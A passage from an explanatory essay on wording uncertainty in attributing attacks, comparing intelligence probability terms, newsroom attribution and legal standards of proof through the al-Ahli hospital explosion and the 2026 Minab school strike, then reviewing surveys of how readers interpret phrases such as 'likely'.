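The BBC made a different mistake when its correspondent Jon Donnison speculated on air a few hours after the blast. He told viewers that the Israeli military was investigating, but that "it is hard to see what else this could be", given the size of the explosion, other than one or more Israeli air strikes. The BBC later accepted that "it was wrong to speculate in this way", but said he had never reported that it was an Israeli strike, according to its statement in Jersey Evening Post's *BBC News deputy CEO admits mistake in live coverage* (2023). Jonathan Munro, deputy chief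 executive of BBC News, also conceded that the "language wasn't quite right", according to Press Gazette's *BBC News deputy CEO says broadcaster ‘doubling down’ on getting language right* (2023).

The BBC's defence is literally correct, but "hard to see what else this could be" expresses a probability. A viewer could easily hear it as roughly equivalent to an intelligence agency's "almost certain", backed by the BBC's reputation. Unlike the Times headline, Donnison's statement included his reason, so anyone who later learned that the crater was small could see that this weakened his inference.

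Soon afterwards, the king of Jordan cancelled a meeting with President Biden, crowds protested across the Middle East, and attackers threw Molotov cocktails at a synagogue in Berlin. In an article in *The Atlantic* quoted by Poynter, Yascha Mounk blamed these events on the misreported news. It is hard to know how much would have happened anyway, since Hamas was making the same accusation directly to the same audiences.

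### Al-Ahli: the intelligence assessments

By the next morning, American officials were telling reporters that Israel had probably not done it. Al-Monitor's *US intelligence suggests Israel did not bomb Gaza hospital* (2023) cites three who described an initial finding of "moderate confidence" that Israeli forces were not behind the blast. The same day, officials cited in WSJ's *U.S., Experts Cast Doubt on Claims of Israeli Strike on Hospital* spoke of "high confidence" signals intelligence pointing to Islamic Jihad. ODNI also sent Congress an unclassified written assessment, which a CNN reporter obtained and quoted (Herb, in *Between 100 and 300 believed killed in Gaza hospital blast*). Six days later the officials briefed reporters again, and The New York Times' *U.S. Cites ‘High Confidence’ That Palestinian Rocket Caused Hospital Blast* (2023) and an NBC News report quoted them.

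| Claim | 18 October | 24 October |
|---|---|---|
| Israel did not do it | "Moderate confidence" from officials; "probably" in the written assessment | "High confidence" |
| A Palestinian rocket broke up and its warhead fell on the car park | Agencies still working to corroborate a failed rocket | "High confidence" |
| Islamic Jihad fired the rocket | "High confidence" signals intelligence pointed to the group | "Low confidence" |
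| 100 to 300 people died, probably near the low end | "Likely" | "Low confidence" |

The agencies separated the claims, much as the earlier clinic example did. Their confidence in one rose, while confidence in another was low. Someone who remembers only that "US intelligence had high confidence" will probably apply the phrase to the wrong claim, because Israel's accusation was against Islamic Jihad.

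The written assessment was inconsistent. Its heading was "Israel Probably Did Not Bomb Gaza Strip Hospital", which on the American scale means a 20 to 45% chance that Israel did. The next sentence began "We judge that Israel was not responsible", with no probability term. CNN's story on the document opened with the stronger wording and quoted the "probably" only further down.

The ratings on Islamic Jihad, "high" on 18 October and "low" on 24 October, may have described different things, without the agencies having reversed themselves. The Times reported that American agencies had authenticated the recordings, and that all of them were second-hand accounts in which members of Hamas discussed their belief that an Islamic Jihad rocket had gone astray. An analyst can be very sure that a recording is genuine and much less sure that the people on it knew what had happened. "High confidence signals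 intelligence" could easily have meant confidence that the recordings were genuine.

There were other reasons for caution. Israel, a party to the dispute, had supplied the intercepts, and the American officials released neither recordings nor transcripts. The officials also relied partly on having seen no pictures of any Palestinian displaying an Israeli weapon from the site. The lack of pictures is evidence, since the Hamas authorities controlled the site and had strong reason to show such a weapon if they found one, but it is weaker evidence than a recovered weapon fragment.

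On 23 October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told Parliament that a missile launched from within Gaza, or part of one, had "likely" caused the explosion. The next day the Americans expressed "high confidence" in much the same conclusion. The two governments may have agreed completely, but outsiders could not compare their statements because one gave a likelihood and the other a confidence level.

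Taggart (2023) reported in *US intelligence estimates 100-300 killed in Gaza hospital strike* that an unnamed senior European intelligence source gave AFP a death toll of 50, far below the American estimate.

### Al-Ahli: the independent investigations

Human Rights Watch's *Gaza findings al-Ahli hospital explosion* (2023) concluded in late November that the cause was an "apparent rocket-propelled munition" of a type that Palestinian armed groups commonly use. The investigators could not visit the hospital and worked from photographs, videos, satellite images and interviews with five witnesses.

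Their evidence was mostly physical. A phone 160 metres away recorded the sound of a munition with a motor, a sound that bombs and artillery shells do not make. The fireball and the burnt-out cars were consistent with burning rocket fuel. The crater was about 90 centimetres long, 60 wide and at most 40 deep, too small for a large bomb exploding on impact. The marks around it did not match the regular fragment patterns of missiles that Israel often uses.

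Human Rights Watch called a large air-dropped bomb "highly unlikely", which is a narrower claim than calling any Israeli weapon highly unlikely. Its phrase "such as those commonly used by Palestinian armed groups" describes a kind of rocket, but many readers will take it to identify who fired it. Human Rights Watch did not determine who launched the rocket. Videos showed a barrage of Palestinian rockets leaving a site about five kilometres to the southwest 43 seconds before the explosion, but the investigators could not confirm that it passed over the hospital. They also saw what seemed to be Israeli aircraft releasing flares nearby, but found no evidence that those aircraft had fired the munition.

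The missing evidence is the munition. A photograph from that evening shows Gaza's bomb-disposal police working in the crater, and a witness said that interior ministry staff took all the shrapnel. A Hamas official promised to show the remnants to the world, but another, Ghazi Hamad, later told the media that the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". Human Rights Watch replied that substantial parts of a munition typically survive. It also noted that Gaza's authorities had obstructed earlier investigations of misfired rockets. When a party holds the decisive evidence and won't produce it, it is natural to suspect that the evidence is unfavourable. Hamas said the war had slowed its inquiry, which was plausible in November 2023, but that explains a delay better than it explains Hamad's claim that the missile had dissolved.

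Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs events from video, challenges Israel's evidence in *Israeli Disinformation*. An Israeli military spokesman had shown a picture of a mid-air explosion on CNN and the BBC and said it was the misfiring rocket. The group traced the object through two videos and found that it blew up 5 kilometres above the ground and 5.7 kilometres from the hospital. Fragments would have taken about 31 seconds to fall from that height, but the hospital explosion came 8 seconds after the object blew up. The object was probably an Israeli interceptor missile. Human Rights Watch independently reached the same conclusion, so this part of Israel's public case was almost certainly wrong.

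Forensic Architecture also disputed an Israeli spokesman's statement that unburnt propellant did most of the damage. It tracked the seventeen visible rockets in the barrage and calculated that all of them had finished burning their fuel in flight. This conflicts with Human Rights Watch's explanation of the fires, unless the rocket that hit the hospital was not among the seventeen or the fire spread from something else, such as fuel in the parked cars. Forensic Architecture did not claim to have shown that Israel struck the hospital, and it called what happened there "inconclusive".

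One wrong piece of evidence does not make an account false, and the same applied to the disputed rocket ranges at Ghouta. But the error does mean that Israel's other statements about the explosion deserve less weight.

The findings had hardly changed by October 2025, when the monitoring group Airwars last updated its entry on the explosion. Airwars' *ISPT0278* (2023) records that most investigations found a Palestinian rocket the likely cause, but that no one has reached a definitive conclusion because no one has produced munition fragments. The group's researchers traced at least 63 dead through testimony and social media posts, which suggests that the European source's figure of 50 was too low. How many more died is still disputed. An assistant could say: "The explosion killed dozens of people, and possibly hundreds. Most outside investigators think a rocket fired from Gaza was the likely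 cause. Nobody has produced the munition, and it isn't established which group fired it."

### Standards of proof

When a decision such as a prison sentence depends on a finding, a court or inquiry needs a standard of proof and can't just call the finding "likely".

UN commissions of inquiry usually apply the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". They typically define it as having a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, from which an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably conclude that the event took place. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons uses the same standard in its Investigation and Identification Team. Member states created the team in 2018 to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine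 on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people whom the team had identified by name.

"Balance of probabilities" means more likely than not. Civil courts use it in most disputes over money or injury, and American lawyers call it "preponderance of the evidence". National and international criminal courts require proof of guilt "beyond reasonable doubt" to convict.

An inquiry may use more than one standard of proof in the same report. Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, died of radioactive poisoning in London in 2006. Sir Robert Owen, the retired judge who led the British public inquiry, explained in his 2016 report that "I am sure" meant a finding met the criminal standard, and that phrases such as "I find" meant it met the balance of probabilities. He was sure that two named men had poisoned Litvinenko, and he found that President Putin had "probably approved"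 the operation. Readers can see from the wording alone that the case against the two men is stronger than the case against the president.

The standards sound like probabilities, and surveys have asked judges to put figures on them. In 1978 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, surveyed the judges of his district. Those willing to give a figure for "beyond a reasonable doubt" put it between 76% and 95%, and almost all of them put "preponderance" just above 50%. C.M.A. McCauliff published a larger survey of federal judges in 1982, in which the figures for "beyond a reasonable doubt" averaged about 90% and also varied widely.

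When Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked judges, jurors and students in 1971 what probability "preponderance" meant, the jurors and students put it at roughly three-quarters, far above what the law means by it. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton reported in 1985 that stating the standard as a percentage affected mock jurors' verdicts, whereas changing its legal definition made little difference. People who apply a standard may therefore have a quite different threshold in mind from those who set it. All four studies concern American courts, so the numbers may not apply to a commission in Geneva.

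"Reasonable grounds to believe" is hard to place on a probability scale. Lawyers usually rank it below the balance of probabilities, which implies that a finding could in principle rest on a probability under 50%. If the threshold were 40%, and the evidence gave a 45% chance that an army did it and a 45% chance that a militia did it, an inquiry could have reasonable grounds to believe each of two incompatible accounts. Commissions avoid this in practice by testing the alternatives before they name anyone, and their findings often rest on much stronger evidence than the minimum. But the phrase doesn't indicate how far the evidence exceeded the threshold.

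The International Criminal Court requires stronger proof at each stage of a case, so a finding at an early stage is not a conviction. Its judges issue an arrest warrant if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that a person committed a crime. They need "substantial grounds to believe" it to send the case to trial, and they must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The court issued a warrant for Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Ivory Coast, in 2011 and confirmed charges of crimes against humanity against him in 2014. In 2019 the trial judges acquitted him because the prosecution's evidence was too weak. An assistant that called him guilty in 2014 because the charges had been confirmed would have treated a decision to hold a trial as a conviction.

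Trials and commissions of inquiry differ in more than the strength of their evidence. In a trial the accused can question witnesses and challenge documents, while a commission often has to rely on people it can't name and investigate places it can't visit. A trial also judges individuals, including what they knew and intended. In its Douma finding, the watchdog's team named an air force, and it has said that it is not a court and has no authority to assign individual criminal responsibility.

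People can misuse the same distinction in the other direction. "No court has convicted anyone" is often true of an atrocity that investigators have documented thoroughly, because the suspects are in power or out of reach. An acquittal also does not establish that the accused did nothing, since it may only mean that the evidence fell short of a very demanding standard.

### Grades for thousands of events

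Groups that record every reported attack in a war can't hold an inquiry into each one, so they use short grades. Airwars keeps two kinds of grade for each incident in Gaza. One, the strike status, describes the state of the claims about who did it. The other is the civilian harm status, for which Airwars and Airwars' *Methodology note* give these definitions:

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
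| Confirmed | A specific belligerent has accepted responsibility for the harm |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report the harm, and a belligerent was probably or certainly active nearby that day |
| Weak | Too little corroboration of the harm or of the likely belligerent |
| Contested | Sources make competing claims of responsibility, or the evidence could support more than one belligerent |

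There is also a "discounted" grade for incidents that Airwars no longer counts as civilian harm by a belligerent.

Airwars gives its top grade only when a belligerent admits responsibility. If an army is filmed bombing a market but keeps denying it, the incident can't be graded above "fair". This protects Airwars against overclaiming, but readers who treat the grades as levels of probability will underestimate the case against any belligerent that never admits anything.

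"Contested" has a similar weakness. Airwars gives an incident this strike status when some sources blame Palestinian forces and others blame Israeli ones, or when no source blames anyone. The al-Ahli explosion is listed as contested even though Airwars itself says most investigations point the same way, and it would have the same status if the evidence were evenly balanced. A guilty party or its friends can keep an incident in this category by continuing to publish a rival story.

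Reducing an event to database fields can also mislead. The same al-Ahli entry lists the strike type as "Airstrike and/or Artillery", although its text treats a misfired rocket as the likely cause. A person or program that read only that field would get an account close to the first day's headline.

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists attacks by non-state groups since 1970. Each entry can name up to three perpetrator groups, each with a yes-or-no marker for whether the group is only suspected. Coders mark a group as suspected when the reports naming it rely on speculation or a dubious claim of responsibility. Separate fields record whether a group claimed the attack and whether rival groups claimed it too. If the sources name nobody, the entry reads "Unknown", as it did for nearly half of the attacks in the edition that covers attacks through 2017.

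The marker is crude because it doesn't distinguish a 30% suspicion from an 85% one. But it helps people who count attacks by group avoid mistaking a guess for a fact, which is easy to do when only a name is listed. Coders can also enter "Unknown", so they needn't choose the most plausible suspect just to fill a gap. The database excludes attacks by states, so the marker can't help with an army's air strike.

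### What the intelligence scale adds and lacks

Of these vocabularies, only the American scale, with terms such as "likely", shows how large a doubt is. When the US agencies moved from "probably" to "high confidence" on al-Ahli, they were telling the public, however clumsily, that their case had strengthened. A sourced sentence such as "Israel blames Islamic Jihad" did not change that week, and the Airwars grade still hasn't. The American scale also covers probabilities below 50%, so an analyst can distinguish a suspect at 30% from one at 3%, whereas an inquiry that lacks reasonable grounds makes no finding against either.

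A probability term doesn't identify who is making the judgement. "The explosion was likely caused by a Palestinian rocket" could come from the Israeli military, a human rights group or an AI assistant's own reading of the news, and those deserve different amounts of trust. Directive 203 requires analysts to describe their sources, but people who repeat the judgement usually keep only the probability term. Attribution identifies the speaker in the sentence itself.

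A standard of proof ties a finding to a decision, such as issuing a warrant or convicting someone. An analyst's estimate of 80% doesn't establish whether that is enough for either, and a court has to settle that before it hears the evidence. The Airwars grades and the terrorism database separate kinds of doubt that a single figure would merge. A claim can be weak because only one person made it, or contested because several credible people disagree. Both might be rated at 50%, but finding another witness might settle the first kind of doubt and probably wouldn't settle the second.

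Only the probability scale lets outsiders check its users' calibration. A newspaper that writes "officials said" has made no error of its own even if the officials were wrong. Similarly, the grade "contested" is correct for as long as people dispute the incident.

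## What would each vocabulary have said about the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles wrecked the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which reports to Iran's supreme leader. In under two weeks, the evidence about who was responsible grew from almost none to enough for near certainty, whereas in the al-Ahli case it hardly changed after the first weeks. An assistant that chose the right words about Minab on 1 March therefore needed different ones by 12 March.

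### The first week

Iran's state news agency first reported that Israel had carried out the strike, according to The Daily Beast's *Military Secretly Admits U.S. Role in Girls School Bomb Horror* (2026). By 3 March Iran was blaming both Israel and the United States, and Global News (2026) referred to "what Iran says was an Israeli-U.S. strike".

American officials ruled out a deliberate attack on civilians but did not say whether the United States had carried out the strike. On 2 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would not deliberately target a school and that the Pentagon would investigate "if that was our strike". Two days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department was looking into it and that "we, of course, never target civilian targets".

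Two reports on 5 March added evidence about who carried out the strike. In one, the New York Times studied satellite images, social media posts and verified videos, and found that a precision strike hit the school at the same time as attacks on the IRGC compound next door. American forces had said they were attacking naval targets in that area, and the Times concluded that they "were most likely to have carried out the strike".

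The other report came from Reuters and was printed in full by Bangor Daily News. Two unnamed US officials said that military investigators believed it was likely that US forces were responsible. The investigators had not finished or reached a final conclusion, and the officials did not rule out new evidence that would clear the United States. Reuters could not find out what evidence the investigators had, what weapon had hit the school or why. A senior Israeli official and another source told Reuters that the allies had divided Iran between them, with American forces attacking missile and naval sites in the south.

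"Likely" was Reuters' paraphrase, printed without quotation marks. Nothing shows that the officials, or the investigators they were describing, used it in the sense of Directive 203, where it means 55 to 80%. The directive covers intelligence reports, and this was an unfinished military inquiry that two officials described to Reuters. An assistant that wrote "US investigators put the probability at 55 to 80%" would be making up a figure. It could safely say only that the investigators thought the US was more likely than not responsible.

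### How "likely" changed as outlets repeated it

Arab News' *US investigation points to likely US responsibility in Iran school strike* (2026) carried Reuters' headline, which ended with "sources say". The Times of Israel's *US probe said to indicate American forces likely launched strike* also kept both "likely" and the sourcing, with "said to indicate". The Otago Daily Times' *US likely responsible for strike on Iran girls' school* (2026) kept "likely" but dropped the sourcing, so someone who read only the headline would take the judgement to be the newspaper's own.

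Other outlets strengthened the claim. Nation Thailand reported in *Preliminary US findings suggest American forces likely responsible for Iran girls’ school* (2026) that the inquiry indicated a "high likelihood", which it put in quotation marks, and called the two officials "senior". Neither detail is in the Bangor Daily News text, although Nation Thailand may have been working from another version. On the American scale, the nearest term to "high likelihood" is "very likely", whose range begins where the range for "likely" ends.

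Middle East Eye's *US investigators 'say American strike most likely responsible' for Iranian school massacre* (2026) changed "likely" to "most likely". "Most likely" could mean "very likely", or it could mean only that the United States was the leading suspect, which could be true at a probability of 40% if there were three suspects. The New York Times had used "most likely" the same day, and Middle East Eye's article covers both reports, so the writer may have merged them.

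The Daily Beast used the strongest wording, "Secretly Admits". An admission comes from the accused party and more or less settles the question, but here two anonymous people had described a tentative view and the Pentagon had declined to comment. The article itself says the assessment was tentative and might change. But an assistant that searched the web that evening and read mainly headlines could easily have counted "likely", "high likelihood", "most likely" and "admits" as four agreeing sources, although all four came from one Reuters story.

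### When did "likely" become too weak?

Over the next few days a video appeared that experts said seemed to show an American Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the area. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* specified that the missile hit the IRGC compound near the school. Joost Oliemans, a Dutch military equipment analyst, told Stewart and Ali (2026) of Reuters that there were no plausible alternatives to a Tomahawk, and that neither Israel nor Iran operates a very similar missile.

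President Trump blamed Iran for the strike. TRT World quoted him telling reporters, "In my opinion, based on what I've seen, that was done by Iran." He added that Iranian munitions were very inaccurate. Days later he said he didn't know enough about it.

On 11 March the New York Times reported that the military inquiry had preliminarily found US forces responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had reportedly produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Reuters was more cautious about the cause. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cited two sources who said that officials "appeared" to have used old intelligence. According to Daily Sabah, the Wall Street Journal reported that investigators were still saying "likely" and had not reached a conclusion.

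An invented calculation shows how much this evidence could change an estimate. Suppose that on 5 March someone judges from the place and timing alone that there is a 70% chance the United States hit the school, a 20% chance that Israel did and a 10% chance that a stray Iranian missile did. Then the video appears. Such a video is perhaps 90% probable if the United States hit the school. It is just as probable if an Iranian missile went astray during an American attack on the compound, but only 10% probable if Israel was the attacker. Next, the US military's own investigators provisionally blame their own side, which is perhaps 80% probable if they are right to and 5% probable if someone else did it. Multiplying each suspect's figure by these probabilities, and rescaling so that each column adds up to 100%, gives:

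| Who hit the school | 5 March | After the video | After the preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 85% | 99% |
| Israel | 20% | 3% | under 1% |
| Iran, by accident | 10% | 12% | 1% |

The video nearly rules out Israel but doesn't refute Trump's theory, since a Tomahawk next door is compatible with an Iranian misfire. The preliminary finding is much stronger evidence against that theory, because a military has little reason to blame itself wrongly. Outsiders knew of the finding only from unnamed officials, so the chance of a false report may be higher than 5%. Even if it is 20%, the probability that the United States was responsible is still about 96%.

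The calculation counts the inquiry once, although several newspapers reported on it, because their sources were probably describing the same work. It suggests that "likely" was already too weak once the video appeared. "Very likely" would have fitted then, and "almost certainly" was about right from 11 March onwards. An assistant has good reason to describe the inquiry as preliminary, but its own estimate should reflect all the public evidence, including the video and the satellite images.

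### A mistake and a war crime

Whether the strike was a mistake is a separate question from who fired. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) distinguished a violation of the laws of war from a war crime in response to the reports of outdated data. An attacker violates those laws by failing to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. A serious violation is a war crime if those who commit it act deliberately or recklessly. The group said the reported findings showed a violation, and that investigators should consider what the people responsible knew. On 27 March, Human Rights Watch (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council that the attack "should be investigated as a war crime", which calls for an inquiry without prejudging its result.

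On 17 September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible and that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said the United States had not properly verified the intelligence it relied on, which indicated that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. In the mission's view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

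Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says the mission concluded that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the compound had hit the school by accident. The missiles went where the Americans aimed them. A reader could take the quoted words to mean that someone wanted to kill schoolchildren, but the people aiming seem to have thought that the building was military. So the strike could be both a mistake about what the building was and a reckless act. Trump's statement in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose may be true, but it doesn't rebut a finding of recklessness.

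It is also unclear who was reckless. One American intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Part of the US government therefore had reason to suspect that the building was no longer military, while the officers who chose the target may have known nothing about the changes. A finding about "the US" combines what all these people knew, whereas a prosecutor would have to show what a particular person knew.

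The White House and State Department rejected the UN report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. News outlets also changed the finding when they reported it. Gulf News' headline replaced "reasonable grounds to believe" with "possible", the word Kent refused to give any odds for, and SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran* used "may have". Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown* made a worse mistake by opening with the claim that the mission had grounds to believe the United States committed crimes against humanity. The mission made that finding about the Iranian authorities, for their crackdown on protesters.

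### How many people died?

The death tolls differ partly because they cover different groups. Iran said the strike had killed 168 children, while the UN human rights chief, in OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026), gave 168 as the total for pupils, teachers and other staff.

| Toll | Who gave it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 150 students | Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Bangor Daily News |
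| 168 children | Iran | Stewart and Ali |
| "A reported 168", including staff | UN human rights chief | OHCHR |
| At least 175 people | Iranian authorities, to the New York Times | Human Rights Watch |
| More than 150 people, about 120 of them schoolchildren | Iranian officials | The Straits Times |
| More than 150 people, at least 123 of them children | Bloomberg's investigation | Los Angeles Times |

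If the last two rows are right, the early figures of 150 students and 168 children overstated the number of children killed but were close to the total number of deaths. Nearly all the numbers come from Iran, which is a party to the war. Human Rights Watch reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some of the names to body bags and caskets. This supports the lists but doesn't confirm a total. An assistant could say "more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, according to Iranian officials".

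### The sentences for each date

These are the sentences each vocabulary would have allowed, given the evidence public at the time. No agency published an assessment, so the intelligence column shows what an outside analyst could have written.

| Date | Intelligence scale | Newsroom sourcing | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | "The United States or Israel likely struck the school. We have low confidence in this judgement, because nobody has identified the weapon." | "Iran's state news agency says Israel struck the school. Nobody has confirmed this independently." | No finding |
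| 6 March | "US forces likely struck the school. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because the place and time fit their operations." | "Two US officials told Reuters that military investigators think US forces were likely responsible. The inquiry is unfinished." | No finding, because no independent inquiry has tested the evidence |
| 12 March | "US forces almost certainly struck the school. They likely mistook it for a military building." | "The New York Times reports that a preliminary US inquiry found US forces responsible. President Trump blamed Iran, then said he didn't know enough." | "There are reasonable grounds to believe that US forces struck the school." No finding on a war crime |
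| After the UN report | "US forces struck the school. They very likely mistook it for a military building." | "A UN mission says there are reasonable grounds to believe that US forces struck the school and that this was a war crime. The White House rejects the report." | "There are reasonable grounds to believe that US forces struck the school, and that they committed a war crime by acting recklessly." No court has ruled |

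The finding in the 12 March row is hypothetical, since the UN mission did not publish its own until September. By then the intelligence sentence could say who fired without a probability term, because the mission had reached the same answer as the American investigators and nobody had produced evidence for another culprit. The UN report alone wouldn't justify dropping the term, since "reasonable grounds" is a fairly low standard. News outlets had also stopped hedging this claim. In November The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) referred to "a U.S. missile strike".

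The intelligence column contains nothing about a war crime. An analyst can estimate how likely it is that the planners knew about the school, but whether that knowledge makes the strike a crime is a legal question. The newsroom column can include the legal finding the day it comes out, but its 12 March entry gives the president's theory and the inquiry's finding with no indication that one is far better supported than the other. A good answer that day would have combined the two: "US forces almost certainly struck the school. Unnamed officials say outdated data was to blame. Nobody has established whether it was a war crime."

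### Is official silence a reason to keep hedging?

Officials who took part in the internal inquiry told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. If so, part of the department already knew who had fired when Hegseth said on 4 March that it was investigating, though he may not have known. The claim comes from anonymous officials and concerns only "some" personnel, but *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported them as "US officials". In November, *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr News, called an American congressman's accusations an American confession.

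The US government has not admitted responsibility for the strike. On 13 March Hegseth announced a higher-level investigation and said that reporting would not "force our hand into indicating what happened", according to GDN Online's *Pentagon elevates investigation into school strike*. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's (2026) *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The next day Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. By October the report had been nearly complete for months, according to officials quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, but Hegseth's advisers had told staff they planned to hold it until after the elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

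The elections did not change this. On 10 November the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to block an attempt to impeach Hegseth, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*; the school strike was among the charges. Around 21 November, Mehr News wrote that the Pentagon still described the strike as under investigation. The next day the Russian site 72news.ru, relaying an article in The Atlantic, said in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) that the Pentagon had not given the reasons for the strike.

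The Pentagon's silence was weak evidence in the first week, since a military that doesn't yet know what happened also says that it is investigating. After nine months it is stronger evidence, because the Pentagon can check where its own missiles went and would have good reason to publish its records if they cleared it. Central Command was also willing to deny other strikes during the war. In March it said that US forces had launched none into Lamerd, the city where a sports centre was hit on the same day as the school. The UN mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that this denial was wrong. Such denials are therefore unreliable, but the command's failure to issue one for Minab still counts slightly against it. The same reasoning applied to Hamas when it did not produce the munition from al-Ahli.

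The Pentagon's silence is therefore no reason to keep hedging about who fired. Otherwise any government could keep its responsibility in doubt by never finishing an inquiry. Airwars' grading rules come close to allowing this, because they reserve "confirmed" for cases where a belligerent accepts responsibility. The silence does leave doubt about matters that only the Pentagon's records could settle, such as who approved the target, what they had seen and why nobody checked it. An assistant answering in late November could say: "US forces struck the school. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry blame outdated intelligence and poor checks, but the Pentagon has not published its report or accepted responsibility."

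## What probability do readers hear in these words?

Between 6 and 12 March, the right intelligence term for American responsibility at Minab changed from "likely" to "almost certainly". On the American scale, "likely" means odds of at most four to one, and "almost certainly" means odds of at least nineteen to one. Someone who read both answers without the scale might hardly have noticed the difference. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked analysts, officials and members of the public what probabilities they take such words to mean, and have tested ways of helping them understand the intended ones.

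### The early surveys

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports Wark's survey of 240 American intelligence analysts, who gave a probability for each of 41 expressions or marked it "not applicable". Sixty-three officers on policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon answered a simpler version. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Probably" easily met this standard, as the analysts' most common answer was 75% and nine in ten were close to it. "Likely", "unlikely" and "almost certainly" also met it. "Possibly" did not, and neither did "serious possibility", the phrase that had caused Kent trouble in 1951.

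The words that reporters attach to accusations did not convey a clear probability to the analysts. They reached no consensus on "apparently", and at least a fifth of them refused to give a number for "reportedly". For a sentence about what Cuba had "allegedly bought", their most common answer was 50%, but only 38% of them answered within ten points of that.

Wark also tested plain verbs. Almost all the analysts put "are" at or near 100%, so a writer who leaves out the hedge sounds certain. The policy officers, who read intelligence rather than writing it, tended to assign lower probabilities than the analysts. For example, they put "highly likely" at 80%, while the analysts put it at 90%. The survey was informal, and Wark admitted that colleagues might have compared answers.

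Heuer's book describes a smaller test with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. They read several versions of a sentence in which only the probability phrase changed, and gave a percentage for each. They largely agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the other phrases.

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, combined 20 studies of 52 expressions. The respondents were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. The average meaning of most expressions varied only modestly between studies. They also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" should mean about 85%.

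Stable averages are useful to someone compiling a lexicon, but any one reader may hear a different probability. "Possible" didn't have a stable average, because it meant distinctly different things to different people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, gives its range as 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Presumably some people take the word literally, as Kent did, while others hear something like even odds.

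Trained analysts disagree as well. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0 to 100%, fitted a phrase. They compared the results with those of 27 British analysts. The table shows the most common answer for Wark's analysts and the average best-fitting number for the other two groups:

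| Term | American band | Wark's analysts | Canadian analysts | British analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 95–99% | 90% | 84% | 89% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90% ("highly likely") | 83% | 83% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 70% | 69% | 74% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 20% | 31% | 28% |
| Remote chance | 1–5% | Not asked | 23% | 17% |

The Canadians barely distinguished "almost certainly" from "very likely". In the invented Minab calculation, the probability of American responsibility rose from 85% to 99% when the preliminary finding came out. If an assistant reported that rise by switching from "very likely" to "almost certainly", readers might not notice any change. The figures for "remote chance" partly reflect a few stray answers. The spread was so wide that at least one analyst in each country must have put the phrase above 60%, perhaps by misunderstanding the task.

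Ho and colleagues then built a lexicon from the Canadians' answers, setting the boundary between two terms at the number that fitted both equally well. The British analysts' readings fell inside its bands 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American lexicon and 56% for the one British defence intelligence used at the time. Such a lexicon matches how people already understand the words, but its top and bottom bands are wider than the American ones. "Almost certainly" would therefore allow for more doubt, which makes it less useful when there is almost no dispute about who committed an atrocity.

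### Testing the American table

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the terms in Directive 203 on 924 members of the public, over half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that Afghanistan's situation would "very likely continue to deteriorate". The sentences used "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" twice each. After each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's writers meant.

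A quarter of the participants saw the official range in brackets after the word, as in "likely (55–80%)". Others could see it by hovering over the word, or click a link to the whole table. The rest had no guide.

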